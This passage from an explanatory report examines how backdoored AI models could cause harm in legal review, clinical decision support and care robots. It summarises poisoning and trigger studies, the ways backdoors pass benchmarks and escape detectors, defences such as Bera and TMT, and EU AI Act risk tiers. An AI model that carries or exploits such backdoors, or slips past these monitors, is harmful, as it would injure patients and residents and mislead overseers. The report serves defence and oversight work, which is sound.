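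The rules of evidence made those figures hard to challenge. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, under a 1984 law, anyone who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this requirement, and from 2000 courts in England and Wales instead presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence that it might not have been. A subpostmaster who said the figures were wrong therefore needed evidence about faults in a system that the Post Office controlled. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, describes "stark" failures by the Post Office to disclose such problems.

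Victor Ingham, one of the subpostmasters, received a 15-month prison sentence in 2005. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction only after the scandal became public, when the total quashed had reached at least 80. The court had already cleared 39 people together in April 2021, according to *39 convictions quashed in post office cases* by the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice. On 24 May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions at once. The people it cleared had waited between about 9 and 25 years.

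Even after the law quashed the convictions, officials had trouble finding everyone affected. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) lists 944 records of people whom Horizon evidence may have helped convict, but 40 of them contain too little information to trace the conviction. The Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026) reports that by October 2025, 17 months after the law took effect, the ministry had identified 611 people whose convictions had been quashed and had written to 574 of them. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that a separate review, of about 100 prosecutions of subpostmasters for benefit fraud, was delayed and still unfinished in July 2026.

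In a 2025 consultation, the UK government asked whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly, and proposed that any reform should cover evidence generated by AI. It also noted that courts use computer evidence in many routine cases, such as driving offences, so requiring proof of reliability every time could be a heavy burden. The presumption would be even harder to rebut for a backdoored system than it was for the Post Office's Horizon system. The prosecution could truthfully show that the system is accurate in nearly all cases, and a defendant who didn't know the trigger could not show why this case was different. There might also be only a handful of other victims with similar cases to point to, rather than hundreds.

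### Which legal use is most exposed

Contract review and advice is the most exposed of the three. The other side can put the trigger in an ordinary draft, and it profits if the client misses something. No judge or opponent checks the work before signature, and the client may not discover the mistake until long after signing. In litigation, omitted arguments and documents can also go unnoticed, but opponents and courts catch many false statements.

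A compromised court tool could do worse harm in a single case, because it could help send someone to prison. This is a good reason for EU law to place tools for judges in a higher risk tier than most tools for law firms. Still, judges normally give reasons for their decisions, and the losing side can read them and appeal. That protection is much weaker if a judge decides custody quickly from summaries that nobody else sees. Court use would then be the most dangerous of the three.

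The most valuable check on a contract happens before it is signed. A lawyer can read the liability, payment and termination clauses in every high-value contract without first seeing the tool's summary. To save time, the firm could use a separately trained second model to choose which contracts the lawyer reads, as in the insurers' example.

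## Clinical decisions

A backdoor in a clinical tool can do permanent harm within hours, long before an audit would find it. Doctors often learn how long they had to correct a mistake only after that time has passed. A patient sent home with an undiagnosed brain haemorrhage may bleed again the same night, and once a drug is in the bloodstream, staff can at best counteract it.

The table applies the assessment sheet to tools that suggest diagnoses, advise on medication or write notes.

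| Question | Diagnosis support | Medication advice | Note-writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who could notice the trigger, and who could make it appear? | Staff see the symptom or patient group without suspecting it. Patients bring it with them. | Staff see the drug or diagnosis without suspecting it. Patients bring it with them. | Hardly anyone would notice it. Anyone who speaks in the consultation could supply it. |
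| 2. When does an output take effect without independent information? | When a clinician relies on it instead of ordering a test | When nobody else checks the dose | When a clinician signs the note without rereading it |
| 3. What is the worst single action? | Sending an emergency patient home | A fatal dose | Leaving out a dangerous allergy |
| 4. How long can someone undo it? | Sometimes only hours | Until the patient takes the drug | Until someone acts on the note, which may be years later |
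| 5. What independent evidence would reveal the harm? | Test results and later diagnoses | A pharmacist, fixed dose limits, blood tests | A recording, or the patient reading the note |
| 6. Can the hospital trace past cases? | Yes, if it kept the inputs and model versions | Yes, on the same condition | Only with difficulty, since later notes may repeat the error |
| 7. How many depend on the same model? | Every hospital that uses the product | The same | The same, plus everyone who later reads the records |
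| 8. What if every copy misbehaved at once? | Emergency departments could miss many urgent cases in one shift | Pharmacists could stop some doses, but might not keep up | Staff would have to recheck a whole day's records |

In all three uses, the patient bears any harm that staff cannot undo.

### Ordinary clinical facts as triggers

*Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* lists demographics, medical codes and symptom phrases among the possible triggers for backdoored medical models. The trigger could be a common drug, a diagnosis or the patient's age group, so routine cases could activate the backdoor every day.

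A hospital cannot guard against a backdoor by hiding a patient's drugs or diagnoses from a clinical tool, because safe advice depends on them. An employer could more easily hide college names from a hiring tool. A clinical tool should also recommend something different for a patient who takes blood thinners, so a tester who finds that the drug changes the answer has not necessarily found a backdoor. Someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether the change is right.

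### Why a bad outcome seldom points to the model

Patients get worse for many reasons, including the illness itself, late arrival at hospital and ordinary human error. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the US. Admission and discharge diagnoses also often differ, as Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, so a changed diagnosis is weak evidence of a faulty tool.

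Suppose a complication normally affects 5% of patients with a particular drug and diagnosis, and a backdoor doubles the rate to 10%. A hospital that treats 40 such patients a year would expect two complications without the backdoor and four with it. But even without a backdoor, the hospital would see four or more in about one year in seven. If 50 such hospitals combined their records and someone checked that combination of drug and diagnosis, they would find about 200 complications instead of the expected 100, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

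A backdoor that responds to a patient group can go unnoticed because some groups already receive worse care. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that misses pneumonia in certain groups. Staff might attribute the missed cases to a known disparity and never investigate the model.

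Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. They reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight attack scenarios. The detection times are expert judgement about those scenarios, not data from real incidents. They rate their confidence as medium for five scenarios and low for three. The longest estimate, three to five years, is for a system that allocates donor organs, where there are few patients and outcomes take a long time to appear.

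Privacy law may add to the delay by making hospitals reluctant to compare patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues describe this as a practical hurdle that hospitals could overcome, since US and European rules both allow some analysis for security.

### Poisoned medical models with and without a trigger

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Alber and colleagues tested how little false information could make a medical model less safe. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the research, they planted AI-written medical misinformation in a copy of the Pile, a popular collection of training text. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that when misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, test prompts designed to provoke harmful answers produced 4.8% more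 of them.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the problem because the poisoned models performed comparably to clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, according to the team's findings quoted in TechSpot. Neither additional training on instructions nor changes to the prompt repaired the poisoned models.

Alber and colleagues had more success checking the models' answers. Their program compared medical statements in each answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which also accounts for false alarms, was 85.7%. Such a check doesn't depend on the model's judgement. But because it looks for false statements, it could miss a true statement about a drug that is wrong for the patient, or a warning that the model left out.

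The experiment used general poisoning, without a trigger. A tester could measure the increase in harmful answers by asking enough questions about the affected subjects. This method would not work for a backdoor unless the questions included the trigger.

*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an intermediate case. Changing 1.1% of a model's weights made it repeat chosen false facts while its performance on other biomedical tasks held up, a result confirmed with 1,025 false facts. Anyone who asked about one of those facts could discover the error, but a general examination would probably not include a question about it.

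Abtahi and colleagues report that backdoors in laboratory studies typically worked in at least 60% of triggered cases, but many of those studies used standard text or image datasets instead of hospital data. These results suggest that a clinical backdoor is plausible, but they do not show how one would behave in a working hospital.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an October 2026 viewpoint by Goh, Liu and colleagues, sets out checks for health systems to make before and after a model enters use. It reports no experiments. It recommends testing models on complex cases that take several steps to solve, because a poisoned model's faulty reasoning is more likely to show there than in an exam question. Such testing suits general poisoning better than backdoors. Goh and colleagues also call for separate backdoor tests and a verifiable history of each model,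 which address backdoors more directly.

### How often clinicians act on harmful advice

The harm also depends on how often staff act on a model's advice, which is rarely measured in routine work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya that used a tool built on GPT-4o between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Staff could press a button to get advice based on the patient's notes, then follow or ignore it.

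A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They judged 99% of the tool's responses to be in line with local guidelines, but found actively harmful recommendations in 115, or 7.8%. A response that mostly follows the guidelines can still include one dangerous suggestion. Inappropriate medication was the most common problem.

The reviewers concluded that clinicians had fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of 115 cases and partly adopted it in 42, a total of 67 cases (58%). *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives 59%, which is the sum of the two rounded percentages. Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes for patients from the harmful advice.

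58% is a better starting point for *a* than the share of all advice that leads to a change. Clinicians altered their notes after 38% of the consultations and, by Agweyu and colleagues' count, acted on 22% of the beneficial advice. Using either lower figure in the combined estimate would understate the harm.

The 58% could be too high or too low for another deployment. The study was retrospective, so the reviewers could not tell what a clinician would have done without the tool. In many of the cases rated as major concerns, the tool had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes, which inflates its apparent influence. On the other hand, the harmful advice came from ordinary errors, and someone who planted a backdoor could aim for more convincing ones.

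Ordinary mistakes could also hide a rare backdoor here, because the clinicians' own notes raised safety concerns in 547 of the consultations, nearly five times the number that contained harmful AI advice.

A randomised trial in the same clinics shows that even a large study can reveal little about rare harm. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had a newer version of the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not significant after adjustment. The researchers found no safety problem, but said that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. If one patient in 10,000 had the trigger, there would be only about a 37% chance that the 4,693 patients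 in the AI group included one.

### Deference to wrong advice

Controlled experiments show that a wrong suggestion can strongly influence experienced clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

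| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were simulated, and the error rate was much higher than a hospital would tolerate. But a backdoored tool could give good advice for years before its trigger appeared, so its users would have far longer to come to trust it than ten mammograms allow.

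AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use it. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% among those offered error-free advice and 73.3% among those offered advice with deliberate mistakes. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

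Citations can also make physicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with AI advice. Those whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. A hospital that measured how often physicians act on suggestions without citations could badly underestimate how often they would act on suggestions from a tool that cites sources.

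Explaining the model's predictions to clinicians only slightly reduces the harm from biased ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points without explanations and by about nine with them.

Hospitals have good reason to use these tools despite such results. The 46 physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI advice, so withdrawing a sound tool would also harm patients.

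### Wrong doses, missed diagnoses and false notes

A pharmacist or nurse often checks a dose before it reaches the patient. If clinicians accept 58% of harmful dose recommendations and a pharmacist stops 80% of those, about 12% of the harmful recommendations would reach patients. The 80% is an assumption, and it holds only if the pharmacist has independent information. If the same AI tool wrote the patient's notes and left out kidney disease, a dangerous dose could look correct to both the doctor and the pharmacist.

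Pharmacists check prescriptions, but a missed diagnosis has no comparable check, because a pharmacist cannot review a drug that nobody ordered. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark based on 4,249 real management decisions, Sivanathan and colleagues report that omissions made up 76.6% of ordinary AI errors. A backdoor that made a tool leave out an urgent scan would therefore look like the mistakes staff already expect from it.

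An error in a note usually does harm more slowly, but it can spread. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested this on the records of 300 hospital admissions. An AI model added an unconfirmed diagnosis to a note, and other models then summarised the patient's stay. The main model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was related to the patient's condition and in 16.1% when it was not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. Standard quality scores for the summaries did not detectably change.

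The summaries almost always described the diagnosis as possible, which limits the harm. But a doctor who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries judged that five of the seven genuine errors carried forward would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The experiment covered one round of summaries. If each of five later summaries had an independent 24.6% chance of repeating the diagnosis, the chance that at least one did would be 76%.

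Correcting a note does not correct the documents that drew on it, so the hospital needs a record of those documents. Abtahi and colleagues add that hospitals may train later AI tools on notes an AI has written. A false pattern could then survive after the hospital withdraws the tool that introduced it.

Diagnosis support in urgent care is the most dangerous of the three uses, because the patient may have only hours and an omission leaves the next person nothing to check. Note-writing deserves almost as much attention. Few notes cause immediate harm, but a false record can mislead the people who check doses and diagnoses.

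### Which checks are independent of the model

| Existing check | Independent of the model? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test or scan | Yes | Anything the tool persuaded staff not to test for |
| Fixed dose limits in prescribing software | Yes, if the AI cannot change the limits or the patient data they use | A normal dose that is wrong for this patient |
| Pharmacist | Yes, if working from original results and the patient's own account | A drug that nobody ordered |
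| Clinician's approval | Only if the clinician examines the patient or the original data first | Plausible advice, especially with a citation |
| The model's explanation | No | A false premise behind a convincing argument |
| Second AI model | Partly, if it has a separate training history and does not see the first answer | Mistakes that both models share |

Goh and colleagues recommend that a clinician approve any change to a medication list or clinical record before it takes effect. This approval step stops the tool from acting alone, but the trials of deference suggest that many clinicians would approve a wrong change. Clinicians would be a stronger check if they recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's.

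The order also matters when the second opinion comes from an AI model. Lopez and colleagues gave models 61 published cases, sometimes with a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis. Including that reasoning reduced how often the models listed the correct diagnosis, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the suggestions that reviewers judged potentially fatal, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. The first tool's diagnosis may mislead a second model just as easily, so staff should get the second model's opinion before showing it that diagnosis.

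For conditions that can kill or disable within hours, a hospital can also set rules that the AI tool cannot override. For example, a patient whose headache reached full strength within seconds would see a senior doctor whatever the tool advised. A nurse would have to ask the patient about the headache, because a rule that relied on the tool's summary would fail whenever the tool did. Such rules would send some healthy patients for unnecessary examinations, so hospitals would have to limit the rules to the few emergencies in which a later correction would be useless.

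## Robots that care for people

If a robot drops someone from half a metre, the person lands in about a third of a second. No caregiver can react in that time, and nobody can undo the fall. The only witness may be the person who fell, and dementia may leave them unable to explain what happened.

Some robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and instructions into movement. Anything the camera sees could be the trigger for a backdoor in such a model, including things people at home don't think of as input to a machine, such as a mug on the bedside table, a drawn curtain or a walking frame left in a corner.

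### What care robots do at the end of 2026

Older people want help preventing falls and caregivers want help moving people, according to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026). The robots already in homes mostly do easier jobs. ElliQ, a tabletop device, keeps older people company. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes a wheeled robot that a University of New Hampshire laboratory operates in a couple's apartment. The robot reminds the husband, who has dementia, to take his medication, eat lunch and drink water, and leads him through exercise videos.

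Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reports that 1X's NEO is on sale for about $20,000, but that a person in a virtual-reality headset controls it. 1X plans for a learned model to do some tasks and remote operators to do the rest (钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*). An operator can see when a movement looks wrong, but operators will watch fewer of NEO's movements as it becomes more autonomous. In Japan, a care-home provider has been trying out a humanoid called cinnamon since July 2026, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

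Robots that lift people without human help are still prototypes. In November 2026, Miller, Almheiri and colleagues reported in *Into My Arms* what they believe is the first time a humanoid robot has moved a medical mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair without anyone intervening. The mannequin weighed 15 kg, and some attempts failed. To hold a 50 kg person, each shoulder motor would need to supply about 375 newton-metres of torque, but can supply only 220.

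The robot, AIREC, learned the lift in simulation and then replayed the movements on the real mannequin, so an object in the room could not have triggered a different movement. But AIREC also could not have adjusted its grip if the mannequin had slipped. A robot that lifts real people will have to respond to what it senses, which makes such a trigger possible.

### The assessment sheet for two kinds of robot

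The table compares a future robot that lifts people by itself with a companion robot that talks, gives reminders and calls for help.

| Question | Lifting robot | Companion robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who could notice the trigger, and who could make it appear? | Everyone sees the object, hardly anyone suspects it. Staff, residents and visitors could put it there, often by chance. | Hardly anyone would suspect a topic or a mood. The resident supplies it by talking. |
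| 2. When does an output take effect without independent information? | At once, unless a separate controller blocks the movement | When the resident believes the robot, or relies on it to act |
| 3. What is the worst single action? | Dropping or crushing someone | Failing to call for help after a fall |
| 4. How long can someone undo it? | Less than a second | Minutes for a call for help, hours or days for a missed medicine |
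| 5. What independent evidence would reveal the harm? | An injury, or a record from force sensors | Tablet counts, blood tests, a visitor's questions |
| 6. How quickly can staff withdraw it and trace past cases? | At once, if they have a hoist and enough people. Tracing requires stored images and movements. | At once, if someone else takes over the reminders. Tracing requires recordings of private conversations. |
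| 7. How many depend on the same model? | Every robot that receives the same update | The same |
| 8. What if every copy misbehaved at once? | Everyone in a robot's arms at that moment could be hurt | Many people could miss a dose before anyone noticed |

In both cases, the resident bears the harm that nobody can undo.

### What experiments on robot models have found

Backdoors in vision-language-action models (VLAs) have worked in simulation and, less reliably, on real robot arms. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made a robot carry out an entire task chosen by the attacker. These succeeded in an average of 58% of triggered trials across three models in simulation, and in 50% on a real arm. Another backdoor, which made the gripper let go, worked in about 90% of simulated trials but only 20% of trials on the real arm.

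A year later, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, reached an average of 78% across four simulated models. The models succeeded at ordinary tasks at rates only three to four percentage points below published results for clean versions, so a routine test might not have raised suspicion. On a real arm, the trigger led to the planted task in 46 of 80 trials, and the arm failed at its instructed task in 72. But it also failed at its instructed task in 32 of 80 trials without the trigger.

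The real arms in both studies completed their normal tasks only 60% of the time. No care home would use a robot that unreliable, so these results are weak evidence of how a finished product would behave. The arm in the *AttackVLA* study also handled a cup and some food, a very different task from supporting a frightened person who may move suddenly.

The modest success rates on real arms are only weak reassurance. Li, Zhao and colleagues note that a planted task depends on the same abilities as the robot's normal work. A robot skilled enough to dress or lift someone might therefore also carry out a planted task more reliably.

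### Blocking a trigger while the robot is moving

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, February 2026) reports tests of a defence called Bera on real robots. Bera looks for parts of the camera image that attract unusual attention inside the model and replaces them with a reconstruction of what would normally be there. The model then chooses its movement from the repaired image. The researchers tried Bera with two models on four tasks: picking up a drink can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. Each test had 30 trials.

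Without Bera, the trigger caused the harmful action in 90% to 97% of trials. With Bera, it did so in 3% to 13%, and success at normal tasks fell by no more than about three percentage points. For one of the models protected by Bera, the robot did the correct task in 74% of triggered trials on average and the harmful action in about 8%. In the rest, roughly one in six, it did neither. Failing to finish a task matters little when the robot is handling a drink can, but a robot that stops partway through lifting a person leaves that person suspended.

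In the main tests, the trigger filled a tenth of the camera's view. Bera worked less well when the trigger was an object that fitted naturally into the scene, which is the most likely kind of trigger in a home. Bera also needs access to the model's internal signals, so the manufacturer would have to build it in.

Another approach is to raise an alarm and stop the robot. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector that learns what the model's internal activity looks like during trusted runs and then watches for departures from it. On simulated tasks that the detector had not seen before, it gave these results:

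| What the backdoor did | Triggered runs caught | Normal runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted the task | 100% | 0.6% |
| Redirected the robot to another goal | 83% | 8.6% |
| Opened the gripper | 74% | 0% |

The detector also caught every triggered run on a real arm without a false alarm, but that test covered only two pick-and-place tasks, with 30 runs each. If a care robot carried out 50 tasks a day and the detector wrongly flagged 8.6% of them, the robot would stop for no reason about four times a day, and staff might soon ignore the alarms.

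An alarm can also come too late. For the backdoor that opened the gripper, the alarm came on average almost six decisions after the trigger appeared. If the model made two decisions a second, that delay would be nearly three seconds, and a person dropped from half a metre would hit the floor long before the alarm.

### Limits that the learned model cannot change

The strongest protection against sudden injury is a separate controller, with its own sensors, that checks each movement the learned model requests before the motors carry it out. The controller slows or blocks any movement that would exceed fixed limits on force, speed or the space the robot may enter. This stops a backdoored model from making the robot move violently, even if nobody has recognised the trigger.

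The model must have no way around the controller, as with the separate program that checks a software agent's actions. The controller must also not rely on the model to locate people. If the robot slows down only when the model reports someone nearby, a backdoor can defeat the speed limit by making the model report that the room is empty.

A low speed limit gives people more time to react. Suppose a caregiver takes one second to press the stop button. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels another metre in that time, while one moving at 0.1 metres per second travels 10 centimetres. The slower arm also hits a person with a hundredth of the energy, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed.

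Force limits protect people much better from a robot that fetches things than from one that lifts people. Holding a 300-gram cup takes about 3 newtons, so the limit can be far below the force that would hurt anyone. Supporting a 50 kg person takes about 490 newtons, and the same force in the wrong place could break a rib. A limit low enough to rule out injury would also stop the robot from lifting people.

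Stopping is not always safe either. AIREC has a monitor that halts it when its balance shifts too far, which is sensible with a mannequin but would leave a person stuck in the robot's arms until help came. A lifting robot therefore needs a tested way to lower someone gently, and the separate controller must be able to do this without the learned model. A sling that holds the person's weight if the arms fail would also help.

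Miller and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee a typical learned model won't act unsafely after a small change in its situation. They suggest force-limited control and touch sensors across the robot's whole body to make contact safer. A robotic hoist could also lift people, but they argue that a humanoid can do many jobs and accompany a person beyond the bedroom. That versatility would make a backdoor more dangerous, because a humanoid can also open a door or handle a hot drink, while a hoist can only raise and lower someone.

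### What safety standards require

The international safety standard for these robots is ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, according to its title in DIN's *Robotics*. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots more broadly. It went forward for formal approval in July 2025 and was still unpublished in June 2026.

The new edition bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. It also adds information on functional safety, which concerns protective functions that must work when another part of the machine fails. Both support the case for a separate controller. But the standard excludes medical applications, and the draft in CEN's *Robotics* (2024) contains no requirements for transporting people. It is unclear whether transporting people includes carrying someone from a bed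 to a chair, the most dangerous job a care robot could do, or refers only to robots that people ride on.

Fixed limits are useful against a backdoor only if an intruder or a compromised update cannot change them. Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025) reports that the US version of the revised standard for factory robots now includes cybersecurity requirements. Genorma's *prEN ISO 13482* lists the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation among the laws related to the draft standard for service robots. A reference to either the standard or the Regulation does not necessarily mean that the limits are independent of the model, so a care home can ask the manufacturer which component enforces them and whether the company can change them remotely.

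### Sudden injuries and slow harm

The main danger of a backdoor in lifting robots is that many robots fail before anyone can warn other care homes. The backdoor would probably not keep causing harm for long in any one home. If a robot drops a resident, staff will notice and can stop using it the same day, even if they blame a slip or a faulty motor and never learn about the trigger.

Japanese care workers lift patients about 40 times a day on average, according to 凤凰网's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026). If a robot did 40 lifts a day and each lasted three minutes, it would be holding someone for two hours a day. In a fleet of 2,000 such robots, an average of about 170 would be holding a person at any moment. If one update gave them all a backdoor with a date trigger, those 170 people could be hurt before anyone had time to send a stop command.

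A companion robot is unlikely to injure anyone directly, but it can cause harm that limits on force and speed don't prevent. Without moving, it could skip a medication reminder, fail to pass on a call for help, or gradually persuade a lonely person to distrust a relative. Haselhorst and colleagues' model, which turned romantic when a user disclosed distress, shows that a backdoor can respond to the kind of thing people confide in a companion.

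The person best placed to notice a care robot's backdoor may also be the person others are least likely to believe. Suppose a robot skips a medication reminder whenever its trigger appears, and a resident with dementia notices 20% of the resulting missed doses. If the resident reports half of those, and the listener takes half of the reports seriously, then 5% of missed doses are caught (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). The first one caught is, on average, the 20th, which takes about 20 weeks if the trigger appears once a week. A missed dose could also make the resident more confused, which would lower the catch rate further.

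A family or care home can shorten this delay with simple devices that don't depend on the robot. A dispenser that counts tablets would reveal a missed dose at the next weekly check, and an alarm pendant with its own connection to a call centre would still work if the robot ignored a cry for help. Manipulation is harder to catch because it leaves nothing to count. A regular visitor can ask the person what the robot has been saying, preferably out of the robot's hearing, and check any odd answer before attributing it to dementia.

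## How risk tiers are assigned, and what they leave out

A lifting robot and a companion robot could both do permanent harm to the same resident, but EU law would probably put only the lifting robot in its high-risk category. Such categories, or risk tiers, determine which safeguards a system needs. A backdoored system in a low tier can do far more damage than a deployer might reasonably assume from its tier.

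### Two routes to high risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk systems and sets few or none for most others. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how the Commission interprets both.

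The product route, in Article 6(1), covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. The AI must be the product itself or one of its safety components. The law must also require an outside body to assess the product, although the European Commission accepts the compulsory use of official standards as equivalent. A component counts as a safety component if its purpose is to protect people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. An energy-saving controller in a gas heater could qualify because a fault might produce carbon monoxide, but a controller that only sets the heating schedule would not, since a fault would only cause cold rooms or higher bills.

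The other route, in Article 6(2), covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act under eight areas, including employment, essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. One example in the European Commission's *AI Act* is software that sorts CVs. Classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the tier. The European Commission also treats linked systems, including groups of agents, as one system if together they influence a decision about a person, so a provider can't avoid the tier by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts.

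Many products have no single purpose. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether general tools such as ChatGPT, or the legal AI platform Harvey, are automatically high-risk because a customer could use them for anything. The European Commission looks at how the provider presents the product. If the provider offers it for almost any use and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the product is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

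A research tool sold only to law firms would stay out of the high-risk tier, because the list covers tools for judicial authorities, not for lawyers. The same tool could be high-risk if its maker sold it for all legal work, including that of judges. A court that adapted a law-firm tool for its judges could also take on the provider's legal duties, because these pass to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

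None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them by 16 months for the listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for products, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), one reason was the lack of technical standards, only one of which had appeared when that page was updated in October 2026.

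Systems already on the market on those dates can stay exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that bought a screening tool in 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without the tool meeting the requirements, even though ranking applicants is a high-risk use.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* says the Commission intends to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, while SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* says there is no formal timetable. As of early December,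 the May draft still appears to be the latest version.

### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can declare that a system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. As Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) explains, the system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicates.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, without materially changing the result.
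- It looks for patterns or deviations in past human decisions, without replacing them.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The exemption never applies to profiling, which broadly means using personal data to evaluate someone. It also does not apply to a system that is part of a larger one that influences decisions about individuals. For example, a tool that drafts job descriptions from a recruiter's notes can qualify, but not one that ranks applicants.

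These conditions describe what a tool does when it works as intended. Suppose an employer uses an exempt tool to remove duplicate applications, and a backdoor makes it mark every application from one college as a duplicate. Nobody reads those applications, so the applicants are no better off than if a high-risk ranking tool had rejected them. The rule on linked systems might cover the tool if an AI system then ranked the remaining applications, but probably not if recruiters read them all themselves.

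### Reversibility and reach in Article 7

Some of the properties that make a backdoor damaging appear in the Act's criteria for amending the list of uses, but not in its rules for rating an individual system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* gives the text of the 11 criteria, which the table matches with the four properties of a deployment.

| Property | Closest criteria in Article 7 | What they leave out |
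|---|---|---|
| Who can notice or supply the trigger | Whether affected people know less, or have less power, than the deployer | Whether outsiders can send the system input |
| What the system can do, and whether anyone can undo it | How autonomously it acts, whether a person can override it, how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | How long the chance to reverse an outcome lasts |
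| How long misbehaviour runs | Whether the system has already caused harm or serious concern | How soon anyone would notice |
| How many people one model reaches | How widely people use the system, and whether it can harm many of them | Other products built on the same model |

Under Article 7, an outcome that harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so a provider could not argue that a wrongful rejection is minor because the applicant can apply elsewhere.

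But only the Commission applies these criteria, when it considers adding, changing or removing a use. An employer does not rate its own screening tool against them, so the tool is in the same tier whether the employer reviews rejections within days or never. The Commission can add only uses that fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as those already listed. Keeping an older person company at home doesn't fit easily into any of the areas, so adding it might take a new law.

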